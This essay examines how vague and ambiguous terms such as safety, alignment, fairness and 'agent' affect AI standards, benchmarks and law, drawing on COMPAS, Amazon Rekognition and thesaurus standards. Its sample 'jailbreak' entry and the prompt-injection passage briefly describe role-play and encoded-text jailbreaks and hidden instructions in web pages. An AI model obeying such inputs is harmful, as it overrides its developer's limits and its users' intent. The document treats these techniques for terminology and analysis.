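# Vague Terms in AI Safety and Their Effects on Standards, Benchmarks and Law

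## How a term can fail to have one clear meaning

AI safety is the work, in research and policy, of keeping artificial intelligence from causing harm. Its central terms are ordinary English words such as safety, alignment, robustness and trustworthiness. Engineers, standards committees, test designers and legislators all use these words, often with different meanings. For example, a company can report that its model passed a safety test while a regulator asks whether the same model is safe, and the two may mean different properties by "safety". Often the context makes the meaning clear and the difference does no harm. Problems arise when people mistake a disagreement about a word for a disagreement about facts, or endorse the same sentence but interpret it differently.

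A term can be unclear in several ways, and the fixes differ, so calling such terms "unclear" does not help much. A label fixes some cases, a numerical cut-off fixes others, and neither works for some terms.

### Words, concepts and definitions

A word is a string of letters or sounds. A concept is the category people mean when they use the word, and a definition states what belongs in that category. "Hallucination" and "confabulation" are two words for roughly one concept, a fluent but false statement by a language model (a system that produces text). "Bias" is one word for at least two concepts. Statisticians use it for systematic error in an estimate, and lawyers use it for unjust treatment of a group. People who share a concept can also define it in conflicting ways.

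Definitions come in two main forms. A definition by features (intensional) gives the properties that a thing must have, and a definition by listing (extensional) names the cases. A drafter could define "frontier AI company" as "a company that trains general-purpose models near the limit of current computing power", or as "Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI". The list is easy to check, but it is out of date as soon as another company catches up. The definition by features covers the new company without an amendment, but readers can disagree about what counts as "near". Many drafters combine the two forms, and readers then need to know whether the list is complete or only gives examples.

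### Five conditions that look alike

A term is vague when it has borderline cases, where no fact settles whether the term applies. "Large language model" is vague. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is large, and a model with a thousand is not. Removing one parameter never seems to turn a large model into a small one, but removing enough of them one at a time leaves a model with only a thousand. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox.

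Other hard cases can be settled by further inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry could settle, from relative ones, which the current method can't settle but another might. A boy may look borderline obese until his mother calculates his body mass index. The philosopher Israel Scheffler went further and warned against ever declaring a question unanswerable, because people then stop looking for an answer. Where a snake's tail begins, for example, may seem unanswerable until someone learns that it begins where the rib cage ends. The warning also applies to AI, since whether a model "can" do a task may be unclear after ten trials and quite clear after a thousand.

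A speaker cannot settle a truly borderline case just by meaning something exact. Someone who announces that "large" means "over ten billion parameters" has attached a new, more precise concept to the old word. That may well be sensible. The encyclopedia's tests for such a cut-off are whether it is simple, whether it is fruitful, and how much existing usage it preserves.

Ambiguity is a different problem, in which one word has two or more meanings, each of which may be perfectly precise. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, give "agent" as an example. In everyday and philosophical use, an agent is a being that deliberates, forms intentions and sometimes bears moral responsibility. In much technical work, it is a program that maps inputs to outputs, possibly in a loop. Linguists call this polysemy when the meanings are related, as they are here. A speaker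 who uses an ambiguous word can choose one meaning and end the confusion by stating it. Learning that the word has a second meaning also doesn't count against a claim that used the first. For example, someone who believes that all bachelors are men need not reconsider on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal.

The danger is that speakers can slide between a term's senses. LaCroix and colleagues coin the word "glosslighting" for using a familiar term so that audiences hear its rich meaning, while the speaker can retreat to the narrow one when challenged. Their definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, only foreseeable effects and institutions that reward them. They also grant that "agent" has a long and legitimate technical history. Their evidence is mainly quoted usage from papers, company pages and headlines, which shows that readers could understand the terms in the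 rich sense but not how many do.

Generality is often mistaken for ambiguity or vagueness. "Neural network" covers face recognisers, chess programs and chatbots, so a sentence about "a neural network" leaves open which of them the speaker means. But the term has one meaning here, and none of these is a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the similar example of "aunt", which does not specify whether she is a mother's sister or a father's. The speaker can fix this by adding detail. General terms can still mislead, because a claim that someone has checked on one kind of case may fail on another. A finding about "neural networks" that rests on image classifiers alone deserves less confidence, because it may not hold for chatbots.

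The philosopher W. B. Gallie described a more stubborn condition. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that for terms such as "art" and "democracy", endless dispute over proper use comes with the concept. He set out seven conditions:

1. The term expresses approval of some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
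4. New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use, and uses the term against theirs.
6. All parties trace the concept to an exemplar, a model or tradition whose authority they accept.
7. Their continued competition plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

One group thinks the most important part of democracy is a majority's power to remove its government, another thinks it is equal access to office, and a third thinks it is the active participation of citizens. Gallie was unsure that democracy met the last condition, and thought the rivalry between such views might mainly increase conflict.

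Fairness is the best-known AI case. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses COMPAS, a tool US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Julia Angwin and fellow journalists found that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and concluded that it was unfair. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because a high score was equally likely to be right for both groups.

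Invented numbers show how both sides can be correct. Take two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 reoffend; the tool flags 30 of them, and also 20 people who do not reoffend. In group B, 20 reoffend; the tool flags 12 of them and 8 others. A flag is right 60% of the time in either group, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders in either group. But among people who never reoffend, 20 of 50 carry a false flag in group A (40%) and 8 of 80 in group B (10%). In general, if *p* is the share who reoffend, *v* the share of flags that are right and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, then

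false-flag rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are equal across the groups but *p* differs, the false-flag rate must also differ, unless every flag is right or the tool catches nobody. A better dataset would not remove this conflict. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the disagreement is about values, and that conducting it in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people it affects most.

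"Fair" might simply be ambiguous here, with two senses that need two labels. Gallie's sixth condition addresses this objection: rivals are disputing the same concept if they all claim descent from one exemplar, and may only be confused if they have none. The same question arises for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly, AI with human-level breadth. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, testing it against several families of definition with evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions that measure task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological test profiles or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's conditions in the AGI debate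 but leaves open whether the parties share an exemplar. If they do not, separate labels for the separate quantities would help more than further argument over the one word.

Philosophers also distinguish between a concept, which the parties to such a dispute share, and their rival conceptions, which are detailed interpretations of it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) applies this distinction to "AI safety": a critic can reject one conception, such as a particular view of AGI's place in human history, without rejecting the concept.

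Finally, terminological drift is a change in what a term covers, over time or as it passes from one community to another. Developers of older, rule-based programs called unintended behaviour a bug. LaCroix and colleagues observe that people now call such behaviour "misalignment", a word that suggests a mismatch between human values and a machine's objectives. Psychologists call the drift that widens concepts of harm "concept creep". Drift can leave a term ambiguous, with its old and new senses both in use, and readers of an older document may not notice that the meaning has changed.

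### The ACLU, Amazon and a face-recognition threshold

Actual disputes tend to mix these conditions. One example is the July 2018 dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The software scores how likely two faces are to show the same person, and the customer sets a confidence threshold below which it reports no match. A higher threshold means fewer false matches but usually more missed true ones.

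*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and used Amazon's software to compare pictures of every member of Congress with it. At Amazon's default threshold of 80%, the software wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. The ACLU called for a moratorium on police use of face recognition.

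Amazon answered that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. In a blog post of 27 July, the company accepted 80% for general uses but recommended 99% where highly accurate matches matter, as in public safety (excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, 2018). An Amazon spokesperson gave a lower figure for police work, "at least 95% or higher", according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Amazon also reran the test at 99% on a larger set of faces and found no false matches. The ACLU of Northern California replied that 80% was Amazon's default setting, that Amazon never asked users how they planned to use the tool, and that Amazon's website showed 80% for verifying users by face.

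The two results do not contradict each other. A stricter threshold should produce fewer false matches, so 28 at 80% and none at 99% is unsurprising, although the databases differed too. The error rate depends on the unit. The 28 false matches amount to about 5% of the 535 members, but about two in a million of the roughly 13.4 million pairs of faces in the search. A defendant and an engineer might reasonably care about different figures. Amazon's count of zero false matches also doesn't show how many true matches the stricter threshold missed.

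*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) treats the dispute as a case of vagueness in "safety". On its reading, Amazon meant a system that works as designed for the customers who contract for it, while the ACLU meant public protection for vulnerable communities. (The paper says the ACLU used the arrest photos to "train" Rekognition; by the ACLU's account, it only searched them.) Under the distinction drawn above, most of this is ambiguity. "Safe when the customer follows the supplier's advice" and "safe as police are likely to use it" are two properties, and Rekognition could have had one without the other. Each sense is also vague, because it leaves open how few false matches are few enough, and 95% and 99% are two attempts to set that limit.

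Labels would not have ended the dispute, though. The ACLU of Northern California also argued that "changing the matching threshold doesn't change the danger" and might make it worse, because its deeper objection was to police tracking protesters and immigrants. A more accurate tool is more dangerous when police use it this way. Changing the threshold would not resolve the disagreement over what police should be free to do.

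The figures from this episode describe the software of 2018. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its face recognition in June 2020 and extended it indefinitely in May 2021 (ACLU, 2021). Rekognition remains on sale, though AWS is closing two features to new customers from April 2026 and leaving the others in place, according to its *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*.

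### What standards, benchmarks and laws need from a definition

Had someone wanted to settle in advance what "safe" meant for Rekognition, there were several kinds of document in which to do it.

A technical standard is a document of agreed requirements, methods or vocabulary. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, draft it, and a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approves it. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it compulsory. Its definitions must be checkable, so that two auditors who never met the drafters reach the same verdict on the same product. "The system shall be safe" is not checkable in this way. "The supplier shall report the false-match rate at the default setting" comes much closer, if the standard also specifies how to measure the rate.

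A harmonised standard is a European standard written by CEN, CENELEC or ETSI at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may still show compliance in another way. A loose definition is more harmful in a harmonised standard than in an ordinary one because it can give this presumption to a product that legislators meant to stop.

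Anyone can write a benchmark without approval, and university groups, AI companies and government institutes all do. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring how systems perform on them. The designer needs a definition that yields a score, usually an operational definition, which states how to measure something. For face recognition, the procedure could be to test a system on photos of known people and count the wrong matches at a stated threshold. Whether that count measures safety is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures.

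A statutory definition fixes what a word means for the purposes of one law. Specialist drafters usually write it, legislators enact it, and regulators and courts apply it. It has to be enforceable, which means people should be able to tell beforehand whether the law covers them, and a judge must be able to decide disputes. Statutes can therefore tolerate some vagueness that would make a benchmark unusable. A benchmark's scoring script needs the line drawn before it runs, but a court can hear evidence on whether a police force took "reasonable" care before it acted on a match, and rule on that one case.

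## How controlled vocabularies fix meaning

Librarians faced these problems long before AI researchers did. A reader looking for books on cars should also find those catalogued under "automobiles", and a reader looking for books on mercury the metal should not have to sort through books on the planet. Librarians address both problems with a controlled vocabulary, a managed list of terms that gives each concept one preferred term, a stated scope and stated relations to other concepts. The fullest kind is called a thesaurus, though it has little in common with a book of synonyms.

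Most of the rules come from three standards. The American one, ANSI/NISO Z39.19, is NISO's *Guidelines for the Construction, Format, and Management of Monolingual Controlled Vocabularies* (2005), reaffirmed in 2010. The international one is ISO 25964, whose first part, on thesauri, dates from 2011. A new edition of that part had reached its final draft by August 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/FDIS 25964-1* (2026). An earlier draft widened its scope to include web navigation and artificial intelligence, according to ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 25964-1, Thesauri and interoperability with other vocabularies* (2025). The third standard is the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

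*A Multilingual Thesaurus Standard* (The Accidental Taxonomist, 2025), by a member of the group revising ISO 25964, distinguishes data models from guidelines. SKOS is a data model, a format that lets software read and exchange vocabularies, while Z39.19 and ISO 25964 are guidelines for building good vocabularies. A vocabulary can therefore be valid SKOS even if it is badly made.

### One preferred term for each concept

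When two words name one concept, such as "hallucination" and "confabulation", an editor picks one as the preferred term and keeps the other as a non-preferred term that points to it. If the editor prefers "hallucination", anyone who looks up "confabulation" finds an instruction to use "hallucination" instead, and nobody has to guess which word an author chose.

A concept in SKOS can have preferred, alternative and hidden labels. Hidden labels can include misspellings, so that a search for "aminals" finds animals without showing the error to other users. Under W3C's *SKOS Reference*, a concept can have only one preferred label in each language, and the same string can't be both its preferred and its alternative label.

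Editors can misuse alternative labels by filing narrower ideas as synonyms. Isaac and Summers (2009), in *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Primer*, give the example of a vocabulary that lists basalt, granite and slate as other names for rocks. They advise giving each kind of rock its own concept instead. An editor who filed "robustness" as another name for "safety" would make the same mistake, and a reader looking for work on robustness would get everything on safety.

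Terminologists, who fix the vocabulary of technical fields, also mark some terms as deprecated, meaning that people should stop using them. ISO's *Terminology work* (ISO 704, 2009) gives "fireproof" as an example. The word is misleading because nearly everything burns at some temperature, so ISO prefers "fire-resistant". "Jailbreak-proof" would also be a good candidate for deprecation.

SKOS handles one word for several concepts less well than several words for one concept. It has no formal rule against giving two concepts the same preferred label, though Isaac and Summers recommend against it. Software that checks a file against the SKOS rules will therefore catch a concept with two preferred labels but can miss two concepts that share a label, which is the problem with "agent" and "bias".

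Controlled vocabularies usually separate a term's senses by attaching a label called a qualifier, as in "bias (statistics)" and "bias (unjust treatment)". ISO 704 puts the subject field in angle brackets before the definition to distinguish, for example, a "pointer" in programming, which is a variable holding a memory address, from a "pointer" in a user interface, which is a symbol on the screen. Qualifiers work well inside a database, where the software keeps them attached, but less well in speech and headlines, where people drop them.

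### Notes on scope and history

A scope note briefly states what a term covers and excludes in a given vocabulary. It can be partial, and often only sets a limit, unlike a definition, which Isaac and Summers describe as a complete explanation of the intended meaning. One of their example scope notes restricts "microwave frequencies" to those between 1 and 300 gigahertz.

The editor in that example set a boundary at 300 gigahertz so that two indexers would file the same paper in the same place, although nothing in physics changes abruptly there. A scope note for "large language model" could similarly set a boundary at ten billion parameters. This would make filing consistent, but "large" would remain just as vague outside the vocabulary.

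A history note records changes in a term's form or meaning. In another of Isaac and Summers's examples, the heading "cruelty to children" was used from 1952 until 1975, when "child abuse" replaced it. Someone who counted publications under "child abuse" and ignored the note would find none before 1975, and might mistake the change of heading for the discovery of the problem. Someone who counts papers on "misalignment" could make the same mistake by overlooking earlier work in which programmers called such problems "bugs".

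### Kinds, parts and instances

A thesaurus also links broader concepts to narrower ones through hierarchical relations. In its thesaurus standard, ISO (2011) allows such a relation only when the narrower concept falls completely within the scope of the broader one and both belong to the same basic category. "Gold" can go under "metals", since both are materials, but "casting" can't, because casting is an action. By the same rule, "safety testing", an activity, can't be a narrower term of "safety", a property, however closely people connect them.

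One of the three types of hierarchical relation is the generic relation, in which the narrower concept is a kind of the broader one, as parrots are a kind of bird. This example passes the "all-some" test (ISO writes "all-and-some") because *all* parrots are birds and *some* birds are parrots. Placing "parrots" under "pets" fails the test because only some parrots are pets. Lindenthal (2013) gives another failure, in which "ice cream" is placed under "milk" and "milk" under bodily excretions. Ice cream is not a kind of milk, so the chain wrongly implies that ice cream is an excretion.

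The test is useful for AI terms because hierarchies that seem natural often fail it. One example is placing "jailbreaks" under "harmful incidents". A jailbreak is, roughly, a prompt that gets a chatbot to do what its developer set it to refuse. Some jailbreaks lead to real harm, but others produce only harmless text, such as a rude limerick, so the hierarchy fails the "all" half of the test. ISO allows an exception for specialist vocabularies. In a thesaurus of domestic animals, every parrot is a pet, so "parrots" can go under "pets". A database of harmful incidents could file jailbreaks under harm on the same grounds. But ISO warns that such shortcuts cause trouble when people combine records from different systems, as would happen if that database were merged with a general one.

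In the whole-part relation, the narrower concept is a part of the broader one. ISO restricts this to cases where the part belongs to one whole only, and names four main classes:

- systems and organs of the body, such as arteries within the cardiovascular system
- places, such as Toronto within Ontario
- disciplines, such as botany within biology
- hierarchical social structures, such as divisions within an army.

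Most machine parts fall outside these classes. A wheel may belong to a bicycle, a car or a wheelbarrow, so "wheels" can't go under "bicycles". Many catalogues can widen a search to include every narrower term, and if "wheels" were listed there, a search for bicycles would return papers on wheelbarrow wheels. ISO accepts listing a few parts that are unique to their objects, such as bowstrings under bows, but advises against doing this for complex machines.

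A chatbot is a complex machine in this sense. The same language model may run inside a chatbot, a search engine and a coding tool, so "language models" should not be listed under "chatbots" as a part. Keeping the two terms separate also keeps readers from wrongly inferring that if a model is safe, every product that contains it is safe.

The instance relation links a class to a named individual. For example, it links "capital cities" to Paris and "face-recognition services" to Rekognition. Paris is a capital city, not a kind of capital city or a part of one.

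Editors often record all three types with the same two tags, BT for "broader term" and NT for "narrower term". ISO offers separate tags for each type but leaves editors to decide whether the benefit justifies the extra work. With shared tags, a chain of terms can mix kinds and parts, and then the narrowest term need not be a kind of the broadest. Cars are a kind of vehicle and wheels are a part of cars, but wheels are not a kind of vehicle. If a file places "wheels" under "cars" and "cars" under "vehicles", SKOS does not let software conclude that "vehicles" is the direct broader concept of "wheels". Software can still trace the indirect link through a separate relation, which W3C provides for widening searches.

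Assigning types to the terms also settles whether alignment belongs under safety, which AI writers often leave open. If both words name fields of research, alignment research can be part of safety research, just as botany is part of biology. If they name properties of a model, the all-some test applies, and alignment fails it on many readings of the words. A model that does exactly what its user wants may help that user hurt someone, so not every aligned model is safe. An editor would need two entries, "alignment (research field)" and "alignment (model property)", with different relations to safety.

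### Related terms

An associative relation, tagged RT for "related term", links two concepts when neither contains the other. Birds and ornithology are an example, since ornithology is the study of birds and not a kind of bird. The relation works in both directions, but two concepts that are each related to a third are not necessarily related to each other. Isaac and Summers give the example of a chain from the Renaissance to humanism, philosophical anthropology, the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. Each step makes sense, but few people who look up the Renaissance want material on cognitive science.

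An RT (related term) link such as "safety RT security" shows only that two concepts are connected, not whether one causes the other, protects it or competes with it for money. Editors who need more detail can define subtypes of the link in SKOS, such as cause and effect.

In SKOS, two concepts can't be linked both hierarchically and associatively. W3C applies this rule to indirect links as well. If A is under B and B is under C, an editor can't list A and C as related.

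The rule is most useful when people combine vocabularies. Suppose one team files "jailbreak" under "prompt injection" and "prompt injection" under "attack", while another team lists "jailbreak" and "attack" as merely related. Each vocabulary is consistent by itself. If someone merges them and treats the shared terms as the same concepts, software will find a conflict, because "jailbreak" is now both indirectly under "attack" and related to it. People can then see that the teams disagree, though the software can't determine which team is right.

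Teams that prefer to keep separate vocabularies can map the terms in one to the terms in the other. SKOS calls two concepts an "exact match" if people can use them interchangeably in many search applications, and a "close match" if they can do so in some. If one concept exactly matches a second, and the second exactly matches a third, then the first and third also match exactly. The same rule doesn't hold for close matches, because small differences add up. For example, a computer-security glossary may define "safety" much as an engineering standard does, and the standard may define it much as a statute does, but the glossary's definition may still be far from the statute's.

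### Facet analysis

A hierarchy works well for classifying parrots but badly for subjects that people can divide in several ways at once. For these subjects, librarians use facet analysis, which they owe mainly to S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian mathematician turned librarian.

Older library schemes mostly listed ready-made subjects and gave each a number. Ranganathan's *Colon Classification*, first published in 1933, lists simple elements for the cataloguer to combine. To classify a book on the X-ray treatment of tuberculosis of the lungs in India in the 1950s, the cataloguer takes one element each for the organ, disease, treatment, place and period, and joins them in a fixed order. Each of these aspects is called a facet. Ranganathan sorted all facets into five broad categories (personality, matter, energy, space and time), but many later classifiers dropped these categories and drew the facets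 from the subject itself.

Under the method's three main rules, the classifier divides by one characteristic at a time, ensures that no item falls into two classes of the same division, and then combines classes from different facets to describe compound subjects.

ISO's terminology standard uses the computer mouse as an example. It classifies mice by how they detect movement (mechanical, optomechanical or optical) and by how they connect to the computer (corded or cordless). These five terms describe six combinations. A single list of "mechanical, optical and cordless mice" breaks the standard's rules, because a cordless optical mouse fits two categories and a corded optomechanical mouse fits none.

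Lists of AI risks often mix different kinds of categories. In the list "misuse, accidents, bias and catastrophe", misuse and accidents are causes, bias is a type of harm, and catastrophe is a degree of harm. A terrorist's use of a model to help make a biological weapon belongs under both misuse and catastrophe, so two people who count incidents with this list may get different totals from the same reports.

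Six facets separate most of the meanings that writers give to "safety", "alignment", "robustness" and "trustworthiness":

| Facet | Question | Sample values |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer of the property | What is supposed to be safe, aligned, robust or trustworthy? | model; system; organisation |
| Thing protected | Who or what should escape harm? | users; other people; property; the environment |
| Source of harm | What could cause it? | technical failure; a user's misuse; an outsider's attack; the model's own goals |
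| Circumstances | Under what conditions? | laboratory test; use as the supplier advises; foreseeable use against that advice; unforeseen use |
| Severity | How bad must the harm be to count? | minor; serious but not fatal; a few deaths; many deaths |
| Evidence | What would show that the property is present? | developer's statement; benchmark score; outside audit; record in actual use |

The bearer, the thing a term describes, needs the most care. A model is the trained network alone, a system is the product around it, with its filters, settings and interface, and an organisation is the company or agency that builds or runs the product. If a model writes bomb instructions on request but the system's filter stops them from reaching the user, the system is safe in this respect but the model is not.

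The two sides in the Rekognition dispute differed on two of these facets: the thing protected (paying customers or people police might search for) and the circumstances (the recommended threshold or the default one). Specifying these facets separates the two senses of "safe", but each sense is still vague.

Facets also keep a vocabulary short. The table lists 23 values, three for the bearer and four for each of the other five facets. Taking one value from each facet gives 3 × 4<sup>5</sup> = 3,072 possible meanings of a phrase such as "AI safety". Many of these are pointless, but a glossary that listed each useful one would still be very long. It is easier to state the facets that matter each time, for example "safety of the system, for people other than users, under foreseeable misuse".

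### Rules for writing a definition

Facets and relations show where a concept belongs, and ISO 704 adds rules for defining it. The 2022 edition, which replaced the 2009 one, still has clauses on substitution and circular definitions (ISO, 2022).

In the standard form, a definition names the next broader concept and then states what distinguishes the defined concept from others of that kind. An optical mouse is a computer mouse (the broader concept) that detects movement by light (the difference). Other interesting facts go into a note. Most encyclopedias mention that penguins live in the far south, but ISO would leave this out of the definition because nobody needs it to tell a penguin from other birds.

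The main check is the substitution rule, which says that a definition must be able to replace its term in a sentence without changing the sentence's meaning. "When a user gets a chatbot to break its rules" fails as a definition of "jailbreak" because it can't grammatically replace the noun in "a new jailbreak". "Prompt intended to get a chatbot to break its rules" works in "only one of the fifty jailbreaks succeeded", but not in "the model has no known jailbreaks", which refers only to prompts that succeed. The term is ambiguous and no single definition fits both sentences, so the editor has to choose between the two meanings.

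A definition must not be circular. In ISO's example, a virgin forest is defined as a forest made up of a natural tree stand, and a natural tree stand as a stand of trees grown in a virgin forest. A reader who knows neither term can't work out what either means. Similarly, if a jailbreak is defined as "a prompt that gets past a model's guardrails" and guardrails as "measures that prevent jailbreaks", substituting the first definition into the second defines guardrails as "measures that prevent prompts that get past a model's guardrails". The circularity is easy to miss when the two definitions are on different pages.

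Definitions can also be too broad or too narrow. Defining a jailbreak as a "prompt that produces an unwanted answer" would include every prompt that leads to a factual mistake, while defining it as a "prompt that asks a chatbot to play a character without rules" would cover only one popular trick.

ISO's 2009 edition also classes operational definitions, which state a procedure, as explanations rather than proper definitions. Drafting rules for standards commonly keep requirements out of definitions too. One example is the rules of oneM2M, a partnership that writes standards for connected devices. Under such rules, a drafter can't define a "safe" face-recognition system as one with a false-match rate below some limit, because the limit is a requirement and belongs in a separate clause. This keeps definitions tidy, but a well-made definition then leaves out the procedure that a tester needs.

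### A complete entry for "jailbreak"

With these tools an editor can build an entry. The word needs a qualifier, because people also jailbreak phones.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Preferred term | jailbreak (language models) |
| Non-preferred terms | jailbreak prompt; guardrail bypass |
| Definition | adversarial input that causes a language model to produce output of a kind that its developer or operator has set it to refuse |
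| Scope note | Covers single messages and whole conversations, in text, images or sound. Covers successful inputs only; for the rest, use "jailbreak attempt". Excludes changes to the model's parameters. Applies whether or not the output is harmful, and even if a separate filter then blocks it. |
| History note | Entry created December 2026. The word came from mobile phones, where it means removing the maker's restrictions; see "jailbreak (mobile devices)". |
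| Broader term (kind) | adversarial input |
| Narrower terms (kinds), by length | single-turn jailbreak; multi-turn jailbreak |
| Narrower terms (kinds), by method | role-play jailbreak; encoded-text jailbreak |
| Related terms | prompt injection; red teaming; refusal training |
| Example | a request for forbidden instructions that a user disguises as a scene in a novel |

The broader term, "adversarial input", needs its own entry. It means an input that somebody designs to make an AI system misbehave. All jailbreaks are adversarial inputs but only some adversarial inputs are jailbreaks, so the link passes the all-some test. Stickers that make a car's camera misread a stop sign, for example, are adversarial inputs but not jailbreaks. The link also implies that a user who gets past a refusal by accident has not produced a jailbreak, because nobody designed the input for that purpose.

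The narrower terms are in two groups because they are based on two characteristics, length and method. A role-play jailbreak may take one message or twenty, so a single mixed list would repeat the mistake in the cordless mouse example. In SKOS, the group headings "by length" and "by method" are collections, not concepts, so an editor can't give them broader or narrower terms.

Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is an activity, so it can only be a related term in the entry for "jailbreak". Prompt injection is harder to place because people use the term in different ways. In one common sense, it means hiding instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. A user can type a jailbreak directly, and a hidden instruction may ask for something the model would never refuse, such as forwarding an email. In that sense, neither term includes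 the other, so the entry lists them as related. Some security specialists class jailbreaks as one kind of prompt injection. They would have to move "prompt injection" from the "related" row to the "broader" row, because the SKOS rule doesn't allow it in both.

### What an entry cannot settle

Each line of the scope note records a decision about meaning but doesn't justify it, and somebody could have decided differently. Suppose testers try 100 inputs on a chatbot. Twelve get the model to write something it should refuse, and the product's filter stops nine of those outputs. Under the entry above, the testers found twelve jailbreaks, but they would have found three if the scope note counted only output that reaches the user. Both versions can pass the substitution rule, avoid circularity and produce a valid SKOS file, so a company that preferred the smaller number could adopt the second version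 without violating the standards.

The checks in SKOS are weaker still. Under the W3C rules, a file is consistent even if A is listed as broader than B and B as broader than A, although W3C warns that such loops cause problems for many applications. The links in a consistent file follow the formal rules but can still be false.

The thesaurus standards were also designed for a particular use, indexing and searching. ISO describes the main function of hierarchical relations as helping indexers and searchers choose the right level of detail. Search errors usually do little harm, because a reader who gets an irrelevant paper can skip it. A benchmark designer can't rely on a reader to discard errors in this way. The "jailbreak" entry doesn't specify how many attempts testers should make, which attacks they should try, or who judges whether an answer is "of a kind" that the developer set the model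 to refuse. Changing any of these can change the score.

In law, a company facing a fine has an incentive to argue that its case falls outside a definition, whereas an indexer has no stake in whether a paper counts as being about jailbreaks. ISO 704, *Terminology work* (2022), is broader than the thesaurus standards because its scope includes legal terminology. Its principles can help a drafter write a clear definition, but they can't determine which conduct a legislature ought to cover or who should have to prove that a case is covered.

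A controlled vocabulary can at least separate the competing meanings of a contested term. In the COMPAS dispute, an editor could file the two sides' measures as "fairness (equal reliability of flags)" and "fairness (equal false-flag rates)", list them as related terms and give each a scope note. Researchers could then find the work on either measure. A court that uses COMPAS would still have to decide which kind of fairness it owes a defendant.

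## Safety: from freedom from injury to nearly every harm

Engineers who work on aircraft, railways and power stations usually define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, though some management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Only some harms count, and *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) lists them as harm to human health, property and the environment. Harm to health mainly means death, bodily injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

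The definition includes the word "unacceptable" because almost nothing useful is free of risk. Any model of car will hurt somebody if enough people drive it, so engineers have to judge how much risk is low enough, and that level differs between industries. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) says that under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide to safety in standards, the limit depends on the current values of society. Designers must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb.

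Safety in this sense depends on how people use a thing. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". A program that finds tumours on scans may be safe when a radiologist checks every result, and unsafe when a hospital short of radiologists relies on it alone.

### Concept creep

Many writers on AI safety mean much more than this. Fearnley and Habli attribute the difference to concept creep, which the psychologist Nick Haslam described in 2016. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. The word later came to cover new kinds of behavior, such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online (horizontal creep), and milder behavior, such as one-off or unintentional acts (vertical creep).

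Fearnley and Habli find two horizontal additions to the meaning of safety in AI. One is systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages applicants of one race. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. A discussion paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit also covered disruption to labour markets. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government for an "expansive" definition of safety, and its own list of harms included poor labour practices in the AI supply chain.

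The other addition is existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. The European Network for AI Safety, for example, describes AI safety as safeguarding humanity from uncontrollable AI.

Vertical creep lowers the threshold for harm to health. Traditional assessments counted trauma but not low mood. Some researchers now want safety benchmarks to cover offensive language, or a chatbot's effect on its users' emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli also cite the EU AI Act's ban on certain manipulative systems, but the phrase they quote, "physical or psychological harm", comes from a draft. The enacted article requires "significant harm", so the ban is weaker evidence that the threshold has fallen.

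They attribute the broader meaning of "safety" mainly to the technology. Unlike a railway signal, which can cause a crash, an AI system can also turn down a job applicant or befriend a lonely teenager. Chatbots also adapt to each user, so a conversation that would be harmless to most people may harm someone who is already depressed.

These examples show that some influential bodies use "safety" in the wider senses. They are weaker evidence that usage has changed over time, because Fearnley and Habli quote documents and do not count how often writers used each sense in different years. A stronger test would sample AI safety papers from, say, 2005, 2015 and 2025, and classify the harms each discusses.

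### How much depends on the starting point

Whether a concept has widened depends on where the comparison starts. Fearnley and Habli start from safety science because many authors see AI safety as an extension of it, industrial standards such as IEC 61508 use its definition of safety, and that definition is fairly clear. They accept that other definitions exist within safety science, and say that their comparison covers the difference between safety in general and AI safety in particular, as well as changes over time. Some of the creep may therefore be a difference between two communities that never shared a definition.

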